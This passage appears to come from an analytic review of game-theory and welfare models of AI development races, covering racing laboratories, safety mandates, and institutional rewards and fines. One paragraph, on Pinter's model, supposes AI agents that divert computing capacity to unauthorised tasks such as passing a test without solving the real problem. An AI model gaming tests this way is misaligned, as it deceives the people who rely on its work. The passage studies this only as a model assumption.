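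The split also depends on what the analyst measures. If the analyst uses the joint payoff instead of the chance of catastrophe, the contest explains about 96 percent of the gap when removed first and about a third when removed second. Removing the contest alone achieves nearly the same payoff as the common rule, because the last few points of safety take another 14 months.

These figures describe a scenario and do not predict what real laboratories will do. The 18 months, the 75 percent chance and the number of laboratories come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose figures are judgments. Gan assumes the 50 percent research share and then calculates how strongly the prize must reward speed for laboratories to choose it, so the model cannot be evidence that laboratories race that hard.

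If full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest explains 69 percent of the gap when it is removed first, 20 percent when it is removed second and 44 percent on average. If the chance is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest produces the assumed research share, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would make laboratories go faster than that share implies. Gan notes that AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe in surveys are 5 to 10 percent. He thinks those surveys fit poorly with a scenario that assumes a full-speed takeoff, but anyone who applied their estimates to the scenario could not use his split of the gap.

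Gan's benchmark is the developers' joint optimum, so it leaves out customers and losses to the public. If a catastrophe destroys all the technology's benefits and does no other damage, a planner who counted everyone would accept a month's delay when M exceeded the rate at which delay destroys those benefits. The planner would choose the racing speed only if delay destroyed 8.3 percent of the benefits each month, or about 63 percent in a year. Few technologies lose value that quickly, so in his baseline the race would probably be too fast even after counting customers. But the common rule could be too slow. If delay destroyed 0.75 percent of the benefits each month, the planner would want to finish in 55 months instead of 69.

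### What policies achieve in Gan's model

| Policy | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| One laboratory slows to 0.06% | 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| Every laboratory puts 25% into safety | 75% | 54% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |
| Immediate publication of all findings | 0.06% on average | 6% |

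If one laboratory alone adopts the coordinated pace, it achieves 27 percent of the reduction in risk that a common rule would. Its rivals slow down somewhat but still compete with each other. Their response depends on the size of the prize. When one laboratory slows slightly, its rivals also slow if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. With three laboratories the threshold is 3, the ratio Gan assumes, so a small slowdown has no effect on rivals, but a large one makes them slow too.

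A voluntary agreement among all three laboratories would not hold either. At the coordinated pace, another month of delay is worth 0.25 percent, far below the 8.3 percent a racing laboratory requires, so each would gain by speeding up again.

Requiring more safety research has less effect in a race than without one. When every laboratory raises its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, racing laboratories put all their remaining computing power into capabilities, and the risk is still 54 percent. With the same safety share and a coordinated pace, it would be 4 percent. Racing also weakens the effect of making safety research more productive. A 25 percent improvement would lower the risk from 75 to 63 percent if laboratories kept their pace, but they speed up and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Speeding up cancels only about a quarter of the gain here, whereas in the previous section's two-firm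 example of risk compensation, halving the danger left the risk unchanged.

Open publication removes both causes of the race. If every laboratory publishes its findings on capabilities immediately, none can get ahead, so speed no longer affects who wins. The laboratories also share one frontier, so when one of the three does more research, it brings everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as if all three had, and adds a third as much hazard. Because the benefit and the hazard shrink in the same proportion, each laboratory weighs them as it would under a common rule.

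That result holds only if all the research is published immediately. A delay would bring back part of the race, keeping some research private would give laboratories another reason to hurry, and foreign rivals could use whatever was published. Gan also treats the catastrophe as a failure to control AI, so his figures leave out harm by people who might misuse the findings. The 6 percent figure is therefore not enough to conclude that publication is as safe as a common rule.

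Research and risk also depend on the number of laboratories. Two racing laboratories put 11 percent into research and face a 53 percent risk, while four or five put in the maximum of 95 percent and face 81 percent. Each of Gan's laboratories has its own computing power, whereas the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model divide a fixed pool of resources. If each added laboratory also adds a fixed amount of hazard, each laboratory's research share can fall as others join, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

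Gan applies these results to the White House Accord, whose four layers are internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. None of them changes a laboratory's threshold of 8.3 percent. If the audits led every company to put a quarter of its computing power into safety, the risk would fall to 54 percent, but no further. Gan adds that making the four layers legally binding would still not restrict speed. The model does not estimate how well audits detect problems, so it sets a limit only on what they could achieve by increasing safety research or making it more productive.

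### Starting from human welfare

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) breaks down a welfare gap that includes workers and consumers as well as owners. Firms in the model install computing capacity, A, and let AI agents run it. Each agent is rewarded both for the firm's profit and for its score on some unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The agent diverts some capacity to that task, and total diversion raises the probability q of a disaster that leaves only a fraction ρ of the economy's output, Y. Pinter asks whether firms install more capacity than is good for people. The model has many small firms and no prize, so it cannot be used to measure the effect of a race.

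Human welfare is

W(A) = log(E − cost of A) + β × [log Y + q × log ρ],

where E is what households have to spend at the start and β is the weight on later consumption. The bracket is the expected value of log consumption, since households consume Y if there is no disaster and ρY if there is. If a disaster leaves half of output, log ρ is −0.69, and one more percentage point of risk is as bad as losing 0.7 percent of output. If only 1 percent remains, the same point is as bad as losing 4.5 percent. The formula cannot handle extinction as an ordinary cost, because log ρ becomes infinitely negative as ρ approaches zero. The agent's score does not enter W.

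Each owner installs capacity until the cost of another unit equals the value of the dividends it brings. Pinter then asks how welfare would change if all firms added a little more. The difference between this social return and the owner's private return has three parts, which he calls wedges:

- **Price:** when all firms expand, wages rise. Useful work then earns less profit, so agents divert more capacity. A single owner ignores this because one firm cannot move wages.
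- **Incentive:** more diversion makes disaster more likely, which lowers the expected profit from useful work. The agent's score doesn't fall with it, so diversion rises again and output grows by less.
- **Direct risk:** people are more likely to suffer the disaster itself.

Suppose β is 1 and an owner expects another unit of capacity to bring dividends worth 0.20 of output. If all firms expand, output rises by 17 percent after wages adjust, and by 16 percent once agents also respond to the added risk. The price wedge is −0.03 and the incentive wedge is −0.01. If q rises by 5 percentage points and a disaster halves output, the direct-risk wedge is 0.05 × −0.69, or about −0.035. The three wedges total −0.075, so a small coordinated cut in capacity would raise welfare.

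In Pinter's example, the market installs a capacity of 1. At that point, another unit costs 0.200 but brings a social benefit of only 0.141. Welfare is highest at a lower capacity, about 0.86. Higher wages only transfer money from owners to workers, so the loss comes from the extra diversion those wages cause.

This split avoids some of the difficulty with Gan's split because it concerns a very small change, and the three wedges add up exactly to the welfare effect. But Pinter lets wages adjust before risk does, and reversing that order would change the size of the wedges, though not their total. The wedges also change as capacity falls, so their values at the market's choice can't show how large the cut should be. Finding the 0.86 requires solving the model again at other levels of capacity.

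All three wedges are negative with one sector and weak enough feedback from risk to diversion, but they can become positive with two sectors. Suppose one sector makes devices, the other makes software, and people use the two together. More capacity in the device sector makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, so the software agents return some capacity to useful work. If this outweighs any added diversion in the device sector, the disaster becomes less likely and welfare can rise. In Pinter's numerical example, a small charge on capacity raises welfare in one sector and lowers it in the other.

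## Calculating welfare when developers imitate success

In the models so far, each developer works out its best choice from the prize, the danger and what its rivals are likely to do. Companies rarely know enough to do this, but they can see which rivals are prospering and copy them. Han and colleagues model an AI race in which developers learn this way. An analyst can measure welfare in such a race by calculating what each strategy earns against the others and how often developers use each strategy as they copy one another, then working out the resulting average payoff.

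### Three strategies and what they earn

Two developers work through W rounds towards a prize, B. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost c, or ignores them and works s times as fast. The developers also share a market worth b per round, in proportion to their speeds. If a developer is unsafe, customers find out and reject its product with probability f in each round. A safe rival then gets the whole market, but if customers reject both products, neither developer gets anything.

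The last column shows the payoffs for one round when b is 4, c is 1, s is 1.5 and f is 0.5.

| Developer | Rival | Developer's payoff in one round | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | b/2 − c | 1 |
| Safe | Unsafe | (1 − f) × b/(s + 1) + f × b − c | 1.8 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − f) × s × b/(s + 1) | 1.2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − f²) × b/2 | 1.5 |

An unsafe developer also risks a setback that destroys everything it has earned from the race. The probability of a setback is p for a developer that is unsafe in every round and p/2 for one that is unsafe half the time. Each developer follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means it starts safely and then copies what its rival did in the previous round.

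In one of the paper's main cases, the prize is 10,000 and a safe developer needs 100 rounds to win it. Two safe developers finish together and split the prize, so each earns 50 a round from it and 1 from the market, for a total of 51. Two unsafe developers split the prize after 67 rounds, so each earns 75 a round from it and 1.5 from the market, and keeps the total of 76.5 with probability 1 − p. An unsafe developer that races a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 150 a round. The table gives each strategy's average payoff per round when p is 60 percent.

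| Strategy | Against always safe | Against always unsafe | Against conditionally safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51 | 1.8 | 51 |
| Always unsafe | 60.5 | 30.6 | 60.6 |
| Conditionally safe | 51 | 1.5 | 51 |

Conditional safety does not help against an unsafe rival here, because the one safe round leaves the developer slightly behind and only the first to finish gets the prize.

Developers don't have to know in advance how long the race will last. Han, Santos and colleagues treat W as an average in *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*. After each round, there is a fixed chance that the race needs another. If that chance is 99 percent, the race lasts 100 rounds on average.

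### From imitation to a welfare figure

The model has a population of 100 developers, any two of whom may race each other. From time to time, one developer compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff))).

Game theorists call this the Fermi rule. The number β sets the strength of imitation. When it is zero, developers copy each other at random, and when it is very large, they almost always copy whoever earns more. When p is 60 percent and a large population is split evenly between always-safe and always-unsafe developers, the safe ones average 26.4 and the unsafe ones 45.5. With β at 0.1, a safe developer that compares itself with an unsafe one then switches 87 percent of the time, while an unsafe developer that compares itself with a safe one switches 13 percent of the time.

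Occasionally a developer tries a strategy that nobody else is using. Han and colleagues assume that this happens so rarely that the new strategy either takes over or dies out before anyone tries another. The population therefore spends almost all its time with every developer using the same strategy. From the chance that a single newcomer takes over each kind of population, the analyst can calculate the stationary distribution, which is the share of time that the population spends on each strategy in the very long run. Social welfare is then

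When developers imitate success, social welfare is (share of time all are safe × payoff when all are safe) + (share of time all are unsafe × payoff when all are unsafe) + (share of time all are conditionally safe × payoff when all are conditionally safe).

With p at 60 percent and β at 0.1, the population is almost always unsafe, so welfare is 30.6. If β is only 0.001, unsafe development still spreads more easily than safety, but chance plays a larger part. The population is then unsafe about 78 percent of the time, and welfare is 0.78 × 30.6 + 0.22 × 51, or about 35. Developers end up better off when they are worse at copying success, because unsafe development succeeds against safe development but does badly once everyone adopts it.

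### Two thresholds and three zones

In a short race, the prize is worth so much more per round than the market that an analyst can ignore b and c. Each developer then gets B/(2W) a round if both are safe, and (1 − p) × sB/(2W) if both are unsafe. The first amount is larger when

p > 1 − 1/s.

This threshold determines which uniform population has higher welfare. To find out which strategy spreads, the analyst imagines that half of the developers are safe and half are unsafe, and asks which half earns more. Game theorists call the winning strategy risk-dominant, and in a large population it is the one whose newcomers are more likely to take over. A safe developer earns B/(2W) against its own kind and almost nothing against an unsafe rival. An unsafe developer earns (1 − p) × sB/W against a safe rival and half of that against its own kind. Safety therefore prevails when 1 > (1 − p) × 3s, or

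p > 1 − 1/(3s).

When unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, because developers there settle on unsafe development even though all would earn more if everyone were safe. They call the range above it the compliance zone and the range below it the innovation zone. The table shows how welfare changes in each zone if a mandate makes everyone safe and costs nothing to enforce.

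| Zone | Risk of a setback | Example | Welfare with no rule | Welfare with a mandate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Below 33% | 10% | 68.85 | 51 | −17.85 |
| Dilemma | 33% to 78% | 60% | 30.6 | 51 | +20.4 |
| Compliance | Above 78% | 90% | 51 | 51 | 0 |

The benefit of the mandate is 5.1 at a risk of 40 percent and 31.9 at 75 percent, but it disappears above the second threshold because developers are already safe there. Below a risk of 33 percent, the mandate is over-regulation.

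A larger gain in speed raises both thresholds. If unsafe developers are three times as fast, the dilemma zone runs from 67 to 89 percent, so a mandate that raised welfare at 50 percent risk would now lower it.

Adding developers to each race raises only the second threshold. With N developers it becomes

p > 1 − 1/(s × N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)).

| Developers in each race | Dilemma zone when s = 1.5 |
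|---|---|
| 2 | 33% to 78% |
| 3 | 33% to 88% |
| 5 | 33% to 94% |

A safe developer can win a share of the prize only if every rival is also safe, which is less likely with more rivals. If all developers behave alike, they share the prize equally however many there are, so the first threshold stays the same.

The second threshold differs from the risk above which universal safety is an equilibrium. At a risk of 70 percent, a developer whose rivals are all safe would earn 51 by staying safe and 45.4 by becoming unsafe, so universal safety is an equilibrium. But it is also an equilibrium for every developer to be unsafe, and imitation leads there in the long run. A temporary safety mandate could still do lasting good at risks between the two thresholds, because once it ended, no developer would gain by being the only one to abandon safety.

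The stationary distribution does not show that possibility. In the example, with β at 0.1 and a risk of 70 percent, only about one newcomer in 2,600 would turn a safe population unsafe. The population might stay safe for longer than the technology matters, yet the welfare measure counts it as unsafe from the start. A government that cares about the next ten years should consider how long each state would last as well as where the population ends up.

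### Why a long race can reverse the advice

If the race takes a million rounds instead of 100, the same prize is worth only 0.01 a round, so developers' earnings come almost entirely from the market. If customers never find out who is unsafe, each developer gets b/2 − c = 1 when all are safe, and (1 − p) × b/2 = 2(1 − p) when all are unsafe. Developers therefore earn more when all are unsafe, as long as p is below 50 percent.

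Conditional safety works much better in a long race. The conditionally safe developer loses a little in the first round and then matches its unsafe rival, so the unsafe developer gains no lasting advantage. In Han and colleagues' formulas, a conditionally safe developer averages 1 against another conditionally safe developer and 2 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer averages 2(1 − p) against either. With half the population using each strategy, conditionally safe developers earn more when 1 + 2 > 4(1 − p), or p > 25 percent.

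| Risk | What developers settle on | Payoff if all are safe | Payoff if all are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Unsafe development | 1 | 1.8 |
| 40% | Conditional safety | 1 | 1.2 |
| 60% | Conditional safety | 1 | 0.8 |

Between 25 and 50 percent, developers are therefore more careful than is best by the welfare measure. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation in this zone should encourage risk-taking, the opposite of their advice for the dilemma zone in a short race, so they put great weight on whether a race will end early or late.

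That conclusion depends on how the formulas treat conditionally safe developers. Against an unsafe rival, such a developer is unsafe in every round after the first, so by the model's own description it should face nearly the full risk. But the formula sets its payoff at 2 without multiplying by 1 − p. If the payoff were 2(1 − p) instead, conditional safety would prevail only when 1 + 2(1 − p) > 4(1 − p), which requires p to be above 50 percent. Developers would then become safe at the same point where universal safety starts to yield more, so there would be no reason to encourage unsafe development. Always-safe developers would not restore the conclusion, because without detection they prevail against unsafe ones only when p is above about 64 percent.

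Detection can produce the reversal without this problem. If customers catch an unsafe developer half the time, developers who are always safe earn more than unsafe ones in an evenly split population, whatever the risk of a setback, even zero. Yet at a risk of 10 percent, developers would earn an average of 1.35 if all were unsafe and 1 if all were safe. By this measure, the monitoring makes them too cautious. Han and colleagues suggest reducing monitoring when the risk is low, and find that an intermediate level is best when the risk is high.

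Speed does not contribute to this gain. The market is worth 4 a round however quickly developers work, and in a long race the prize has little effect on earnings. Unsafe developers earn more only because they avoid the cost of safety. The formulas therefore support the reversal only as a reason to spend less on precautions, although *To regulate or not* describes it as a reason to promote speedy innovation.

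### What the average payoff rewards

In a short race, the innovation zone exists only because Han and colleagues average payoffs over rounds. Two safe developers each earn 51 per round for 100 rounds, or 5,100 in total. Two unsafe developers who avoid a setback each earn the same total in two-thirds of the time, at 76.5 per round for 66.7 rounds. If the analyst compared totals per race, universal safety would be better at any risk above zero. If developers also imitated each other based on totals, the dilemma zone would run from zero to 67 percent.

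Averaging over rounds makes sense if developers can start another race, for an equally valuable prize, as soon as one ends. Three unsafe races then fit into the time of two safe ones. A company that releases a new product every year may roughly fit this description, but a race for lasting supremacy may have only one prize. Speed then brings that prize sooner, and the analyst can value this benefit with a discount rate. If the safe race takes 10 years and the unsafe one 6.7, a rate of 3 percent a year makes the earlier prize worth about 10.5 percent more. Universal safety would be better whenever the risk exceeded 9.5 percent, compared with 33 percent in the original calculation. At a risk of 20 percent, a safety mandate that looks like over-regulation in the original calculation would raise welfare.

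The measure also counts only developers' welfare. In the innovation zone at a risk of 10 percent, an unsafe developer expects to lose 7.65 a round to setbacks, and a mandate reduces its payoff by 17.85 overall. If outsiders lost more than 2.3 times as much as the developer from each setback, the mandate would raise total welfare. In the long race at a risk of 40 percent, the advice to encourage unsafe development would reverse if outsiders lost only a quarter as much as the developer. Counting customers' gains from an earlier product would strengthen the case for unsafe development in a short race. In a long race, customers have no such gain under the formulas because earlier arrival has almost no value.

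Detection complicates the comparison too. When customers reject a product, its value disappears, and a quarter of the time they reject both. That reduces an unsafe developer's payoff from 2 to 1.5 a round, so part of the measured loss from unsafe development comes from how the model punishes it. A fine would instead transfer the money to the government. Detection also doesn't prevent a setback or stop an unsafe developer from winning the prize, so it hardly affects a short race. Extending the punishment over several rounds doesn't change this. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* leaves out detection and gets the same three zones before it adds rewards and penalties.

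### Shared disasters and shared prizes

Han and colleagues also consider a version with collective risk, in which an unsafe developer's setback also harms a safe rival. They find that the thresholds for a short race do not change. But a safe developer earns only 1.8 a round against an unsafe rival, so the setback can reduce its payoff very little. Two unsafe developers keep their original payoff of 76.5(1 − p), as if neither could be harmed by the other's setback.

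The paper does not calculate what happens if each developer's disaster is independent and ruins both of them. Two unsafe developers would then keep their earnings only if neither had a disaster, which has probability (1 − p)². Universal safety would pay more when (1 − p)² × s < 1, or

p > 1 − 1/√s.

With s at 1.5, this threshold is about 18 percent instead of 33. At a risk of 25 percent, the payoff when all are unsafe falls from 57.4 to 43.0, so a mandate produces a gain of 8.0 instead of a loss of 6.4. The second threshold also falls, from 78 to about 71 percent, because unsafe developers now pose more danger to one another. The model's result about collective risk is therefore little reassurance about disasters that affect the whole industry.

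In the long race, the paper's version of collective risk raises the threshold for conditional safety from 25 to 50 percent, because a conditionally safe developer that matches an unsafe rival now bears the danger. The case for encouraging danger disappears, as it does when the formula includes the risk from that developer's own unsafe rounds.

Another assumption is that the loser gets none of the prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all contests, when advanced AI might support several successful products. It also mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal to share extraordinary profits from AI more widely. Suppose the loser of a short race keeps a quarter of the prize even if the winner has a setback. The first threshold stays at 33 percent, because developers who behave alike still split the prize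 equally. But safe developers earn much more against unsafe ones, so the second threshold falls from 78 to 53 percent. At a risk of 60 percent, sharing the prize would lead developers to act safely without a mandate.

### How people play the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides some evidence on whether people behave as the model assumes. The 338 participants played in pairs for the same market payoffs as in the example, but without detection. Each game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after every further round, so games averaged nine rounds. Whoever had made more progress won a prize of 100. The winner could then lose all their earnings to a setback, which did not affect their rival. The probability of a setback depended on how often the winner had been unsafe, and for someone who was always unsafe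 it was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The experiment's own evolutionary model adds a strategy that Han and colleagues left out, in which a developer starts out unsafe and then copies its rival. When imitation is strong, this strategy does best at a maximum risk of 60 percent, and conditional safety does best at 90 percent. The participants did not follow this pattern. In a comparison planned beforehand, the researchers found no significant difference between the two risk levels in how often participants were unsafe. Their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

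The rival's previous move did predict an unsafe choice. This supports including conditional strategies in the model, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it does not prove that one player's move caused the other's. Matching a rival's move is also different from copying whoever earns most, because someone who matches an unsafe rival may be trying not to fall behind, whatever the rival has earned.

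The evolutionary model fitted the data best when imitation was very weak (β = 0.01) and players had a 5 percent chance of trying a strategy at random. If companies were this erratic, safe and unsafe developers would coexist in every zone. A mandate would then raise welfare somewhat even in the compliance zone, because some developers there would otherwise be unsafe. It would do less damage in the innovation zone, because some developers there would already be safe. Han and colleagues likewise suggest that encouragement could help in the outer zones when developers imitate too weakly to settle on the better strategy.

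### Developers with unequal connections

In Han and colleagues' population, any developer may compete with any other. Real companies compete in different markets, and some have many more rivals than others. Later simulations placed always-safe and always-unsafe developers on networks, where each raced against and copied only its neighbours.

On a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours, the results are almost the same as before. They change much more on networks where most developers have a few connections and a small number, called hubs, have very many. On these networks, safe development survives over a wider range of risk levels in a short race, so less of the dilemma zone needs regulation. In a long race, developers take more risks. This mostly raises welfare by the model's measure, but developers sometimes keep taking risks at levels where universal safety would yield higher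 payoffs.

Much of the difference comes from how the simulations measure success. A developer's score is the sum of its payoffs from all its races, so a hub can earn far more than a developer with few rivals, and its neighbours tend to copy it. When the researchers divided each score by the number of connections, the results were close to those for a population without hubs. The effect of inequality on safety therefore depends on whether companies copy the rival with the highest total profit or the one with the highest return per market. If they copy the one with the highest return per market, a regulator has little reason to expect the network to make the race safer.

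In some simulations, the best-connected developers, or hubs, also committed permanently to safety. In the dilemma zone of a short race, a few committed hubs can greatly reduce unsafe development. In the innovation zone, the same commitments spread more slowly to other developers, so they lose less of the gain from speed than a universal mandate would. A regulator who did not know which zone the race was in might therefore prefer to start with the hubs.

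In a long race, that policy can do much more than the regulator intends. In a population of 1,000, one permanently safe developer in the largest hub was usually enough to make everyone safe. When the risk is high, this achieves nearly everything that a mandate would. When the risk is low, it lowers the developers' average payoff, even though the other 999 are exempt from the rule.

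## Subtracting the cost of regulation

The mandates compared so far cost nothing to enforce. Real enforcement takes money, so an analyst who compares regimes should use net social welfare:

net social welfare = total payoff of the population − the regulator's expected spending

Spending is an expected figure because it depends on how many developers the regulator has to pay or punish, which depends on how they respond to the rule. In the short race where unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, developers each get 51 a round if all are safe and 76.5 × (1 − p) if all are unsafe, where p is the risk of a setback. If enforcement costs 10 per developer per round, a safety mandate leaves 41, so it raises welfare only when p is above 46 percent, compared with 33 percent when enforcement is free. Above 78 percent, developers are safe even without a mandate, so enforcing one lowers welfare by 10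 per developer per round.

Most research on net welfare uses simpler games than races. In the donation game, each of two players can cooperate by paying a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b, or defect by giving nothing. If b is 2 and c is 1, two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

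The game has no prize, time pressure or disaster, and more cooperation always raises the total payoff before enforcement costs. In some races, however, universal safety lowers developers' payoffs even when it costs nothing to enforce. But in both the game and a race, as compliance spreads, a regulator spends more on rewarding those who comply and less on punishing those who don't.

### Compliance, cost and welfare as goals

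Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations*, look for the cheapest incentive that secures a minimum level of cooperation. Their players copy success by the Fermi rule. In a population of N players, the long-run share who cooperate is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (N − 1) × (I − L)))

where β is the strength of imitation and I is the amount the incentive adds to a cooperator's payoff or takes from a defector's. L is how much less a cooperator would otherwise earn than a defector, which is c + b/(N − 1). With 50 players and the payoffs above, L is 1.04. An incentive of exactly that size makes the two strategies equally profitable, and half the population cooperates on average.

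Suppose the regulator uses rewards with an efficiency of 0.7, so each unit it spends adds 0.7 to a cooperator's payoff. Net welfare per head is then the share who cooperate times (1 + I − I/0.7). The table shows long-run averages when β is 0.1.

| Regulator's goal | Reward received | Share cooperating | Spending per head | Net welfare per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest spending | 0 | 1% | 0 | 0.01 |
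| Highest net welfare | 1.30 | 78% | 1.45 | 0.35 |
| Lowest spending that secures 95% cooperation | 1.64 | 95% | 2.23 | 0.28 |
| Most cooperation, with rewards of up to 3 | 3 | almost 100% | 4.29 | −0.29 |

Each goal leads to a different policy. Raising cooperation from 78 to 95 percent lowers welfare because the regulator must pay the higher reward to everyone, including those who would have cooperated for less, and 30 percent of what it spends is lost. At a reward of 3, those losses exceed the whole benefit of cooperation.

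Duong and Han instead add up the regulator's payments from when one player departs from what everyone else is doing until the whole population behaves alike again. By this measure, rewards cost less than punishments of the same size when I is below L, because there are few cooperators to pay, and more when I is above L, because there are few defectors to punish.

A larger incentive can cost less in total. When imitation is very strong, raising the reward from exactly 1.04 to slightly more cuts expected spending by 39 percent in a population of 50. At 1.04 nobody has a reason to switch, so the two behaviours coexist for a long time while the regulator keeps paying. A slightly larger reward ends this coexistence sooner. With weak imitation, the cheapest policy is the smallest incentive that secures the required cooperation, but with strong imitation the analyst also has to check whether a larger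 one would cost less.

### Why the best incentive may be moderate

Han, Duong and Perc added the players' payoffs to this calculation in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, a 2024 preprint published that November in the *Journal of The Royal Society Interface*. They used the same payoffs and a population of 50, and compared institutional incentives with peer incentives, where players give up some of their own payoff to reward or punish one another. Peer punishment often produces more cooperation than peer reward, especially when each unit spent has a large effect. But it leaves welfare lower, and welfare typically falls further as that effect grows. Institutional rewards and punishments achieve similar levels of cooperation, but rewards keep net welfare positive under a much wider range of conditions.

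The preprint's population payoff formula gives an average per head, but its spending formula gives a total for all 50 players, so an analyst has to divide the spending by 50 before subtracting it. For example, a reward of 1.2 at an efficiency of 0.7 costs 1.71 per cooperator. If 25 players cooperate, the regulator spends 42.9 in total, or 0.86 per head. The average payoff is 0.5 × (1 + 1.2) = 1.1, so net welfare is 0.24 per head.

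According to Han, Duong and Perc, a reward of about 1.2 is best at this efficiency, even though only about half the population then cooperates. Larger rewards lose more of the money. Each cooperator adds 0.49 to net welfare at a reward of 1.2 but nothing at 2.33.

For punishment with an efficiency of 3, the preprint reports that the best penalty is about 1.6, with about 80 percent cooperating. Each punished defector loses 1.6 and costs the regulator 0.53, so net welfare per head is 0.8 − 0.2 × 2.13, or about 0.37. If a heavier penalty brought cooperation close to 100 percent, almost nobody would be punished and welfare would be close to 1. The reported optimum therefore does not follow from the preprint's formulas, and it is weak evidence that a regulator should tolerate some violations.

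### When the cheapest policy is also the best

Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, derive the conditions under which the goals agree. If i players cooperate and the regulator spends θ on each of them, net welfare in the donation game is

i × (b − c + (a − 1) × θ)

where a is the efficiency of the reward. When a is 1, the reward moves money from the regulator to the players without loss. When a is below 1, some is lost on the way, and when a is above 1, the reward creates value.

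When the regulator must secure a given level of cooperation, the cheapest policy is usually the smallest reward that does so. That reward is also the best for welfare if any larger one would lower welfare, which can happen when rewards are inefficient. If welfare peaks at a larger reward than the target requires, the regulator can raise welfare by spending more. If it peaks at a smaller reward, meeting the target requires spending more than is best for welfare, as with the 95 percent target in the table above. The conflict between low spending and high welfare is greatest when a is above 1, because welfare then tends to keep rising with the reward.

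The paper also proves that the best reward is either zero or close to the amount that makes cooperating and defecting equally profitable, which is 1.04 in the example. When the best reward isn't zero, it gets closer to this amount as imitation gets stronger. This is sensible advice for inefficient rewards, because when players readily copy success, a reward slightly above 1.04 is enough to make everyone cooperate, and any more would be wasted.

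When a is exactly 1, though, the peak comes from how the paper adds up welfare. Like Duong and Han, it counts only the period in which some players cooperate and others defect, so the total is larger when that period lasts longer. With 50 players and very strong imitation, the total is about 11,200 at a reward of 1.04 and about 6,850 at a slightly larger reward, even though the larger reward nearly always leads to full cooperation. If welfare were averaged over the long run instead, a larger reward would never lower it at this efficiency.

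Leaving out the period after everyone has settled on the same behaviour matters even more when comparing rewards with fines. The next table shows net welfare per head when a reward or fine changes a person's payoff by 2. At an efficiency of 0.7, this costs the regulator 2.86 per person rewarded or fined.

| Incentive | Half the population cooperates | Everyone cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.07 | 0.14 |
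| Fine | −1.93 | 1.00 |

The fine is much worse during the transition but much better once everyone complies. Nguyen and colleagues find that, by their measure, rewards are better than equally efficient fines at every strength, as long as efficiency is above a threshold. This threshold works out to about 0.10 for 50 players. They also find that the best fine is often zero, and they had to assume a benefit 25 times the cost of cooperating to get a positive one.

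Those findings apply while the population is still changing. If it settles quickly and stays settled, the last column is a better guide, and fines cost far less than rewards because nobody has to pay a fine, while everyone receives a reward. A technology race could end before developers settle, so an analyst needs to estimate how long the transition would take and count welfare both during and after it.

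### Rewards that create value and fines that destroy it

The comparison also depends on how much a reward is worth to the developer relative to what it costs the regulator. If a reward adds 2 to a developer's payoff and costs the regulator 1, each reward raises total welfare by 1, even if it changes nobody's behaviour. Some rewards might work this way, such as letting careful developers use a government testing facility that is worth more to them than it costs to run. A cash payment cannot, because taxpayers lose at least as much as the developer receives.

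Nguyen and colleagues' formula can overstate how much society loses from a fine. If a fine of 2 costs 1 to impose, the formula subtracts both amounts, for a loss of 3. That is right if the penalty destroys something, such as a product that the developer has to scrap. But if the government collects the fine and spends it on something worth 2, society loses only the 1 spent on imposing the fine.

In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, each one who is careful adds 1 to total welfare. Without regulation, 30 are careful. A reward or a fine of 2 would raise that number to 80.

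| Regime | Calculation | Net welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 30 × 1 | 30 |
| Reward of 2 that costs 1 | 80 × (1 + 2 − 1) | 160 |
| Cash reward of 2 that costs 2.5, including administration | 80 × (1 + 2 − 2.5) | 40 |
| Fine of 2 that costs 1 to impose, revenue lost | 80 − 20 × 3 | 20 |
| Fine of 2 that costs 1 to impose, revenue collected | 80 − 20 × 1 | 60 |

All four incentives produce the same behaviour. The cash reward yields more welfare than the fine if the fine's revenue is lost, but less if the government collects it. If the revenue is lost, the fine is also worse than no regulation. A reward that creates value yields the most welfare in the table, but half of its 160 comes from the assumption that each payment is worth 1 more than it costs.

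If the government collects the fines, Nguyen and colleagues' threshold also changes. For 50 players, the efficiency above which rewards are always better rises from about 0.10 to 0.18. The threshold is still low because their measure leaves out the settled state in which fines do best.

### Players who reward and punish each other

Developers can also enforce good conduct among themselves, for example by refusing to work with a careless rival. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with 10,000 players on a square grid, each playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against four neighbours. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Some cooperators also give up some of their own payoff, either to reduce a defector's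 (punishers) or to increase a cooperator's (rewarders).

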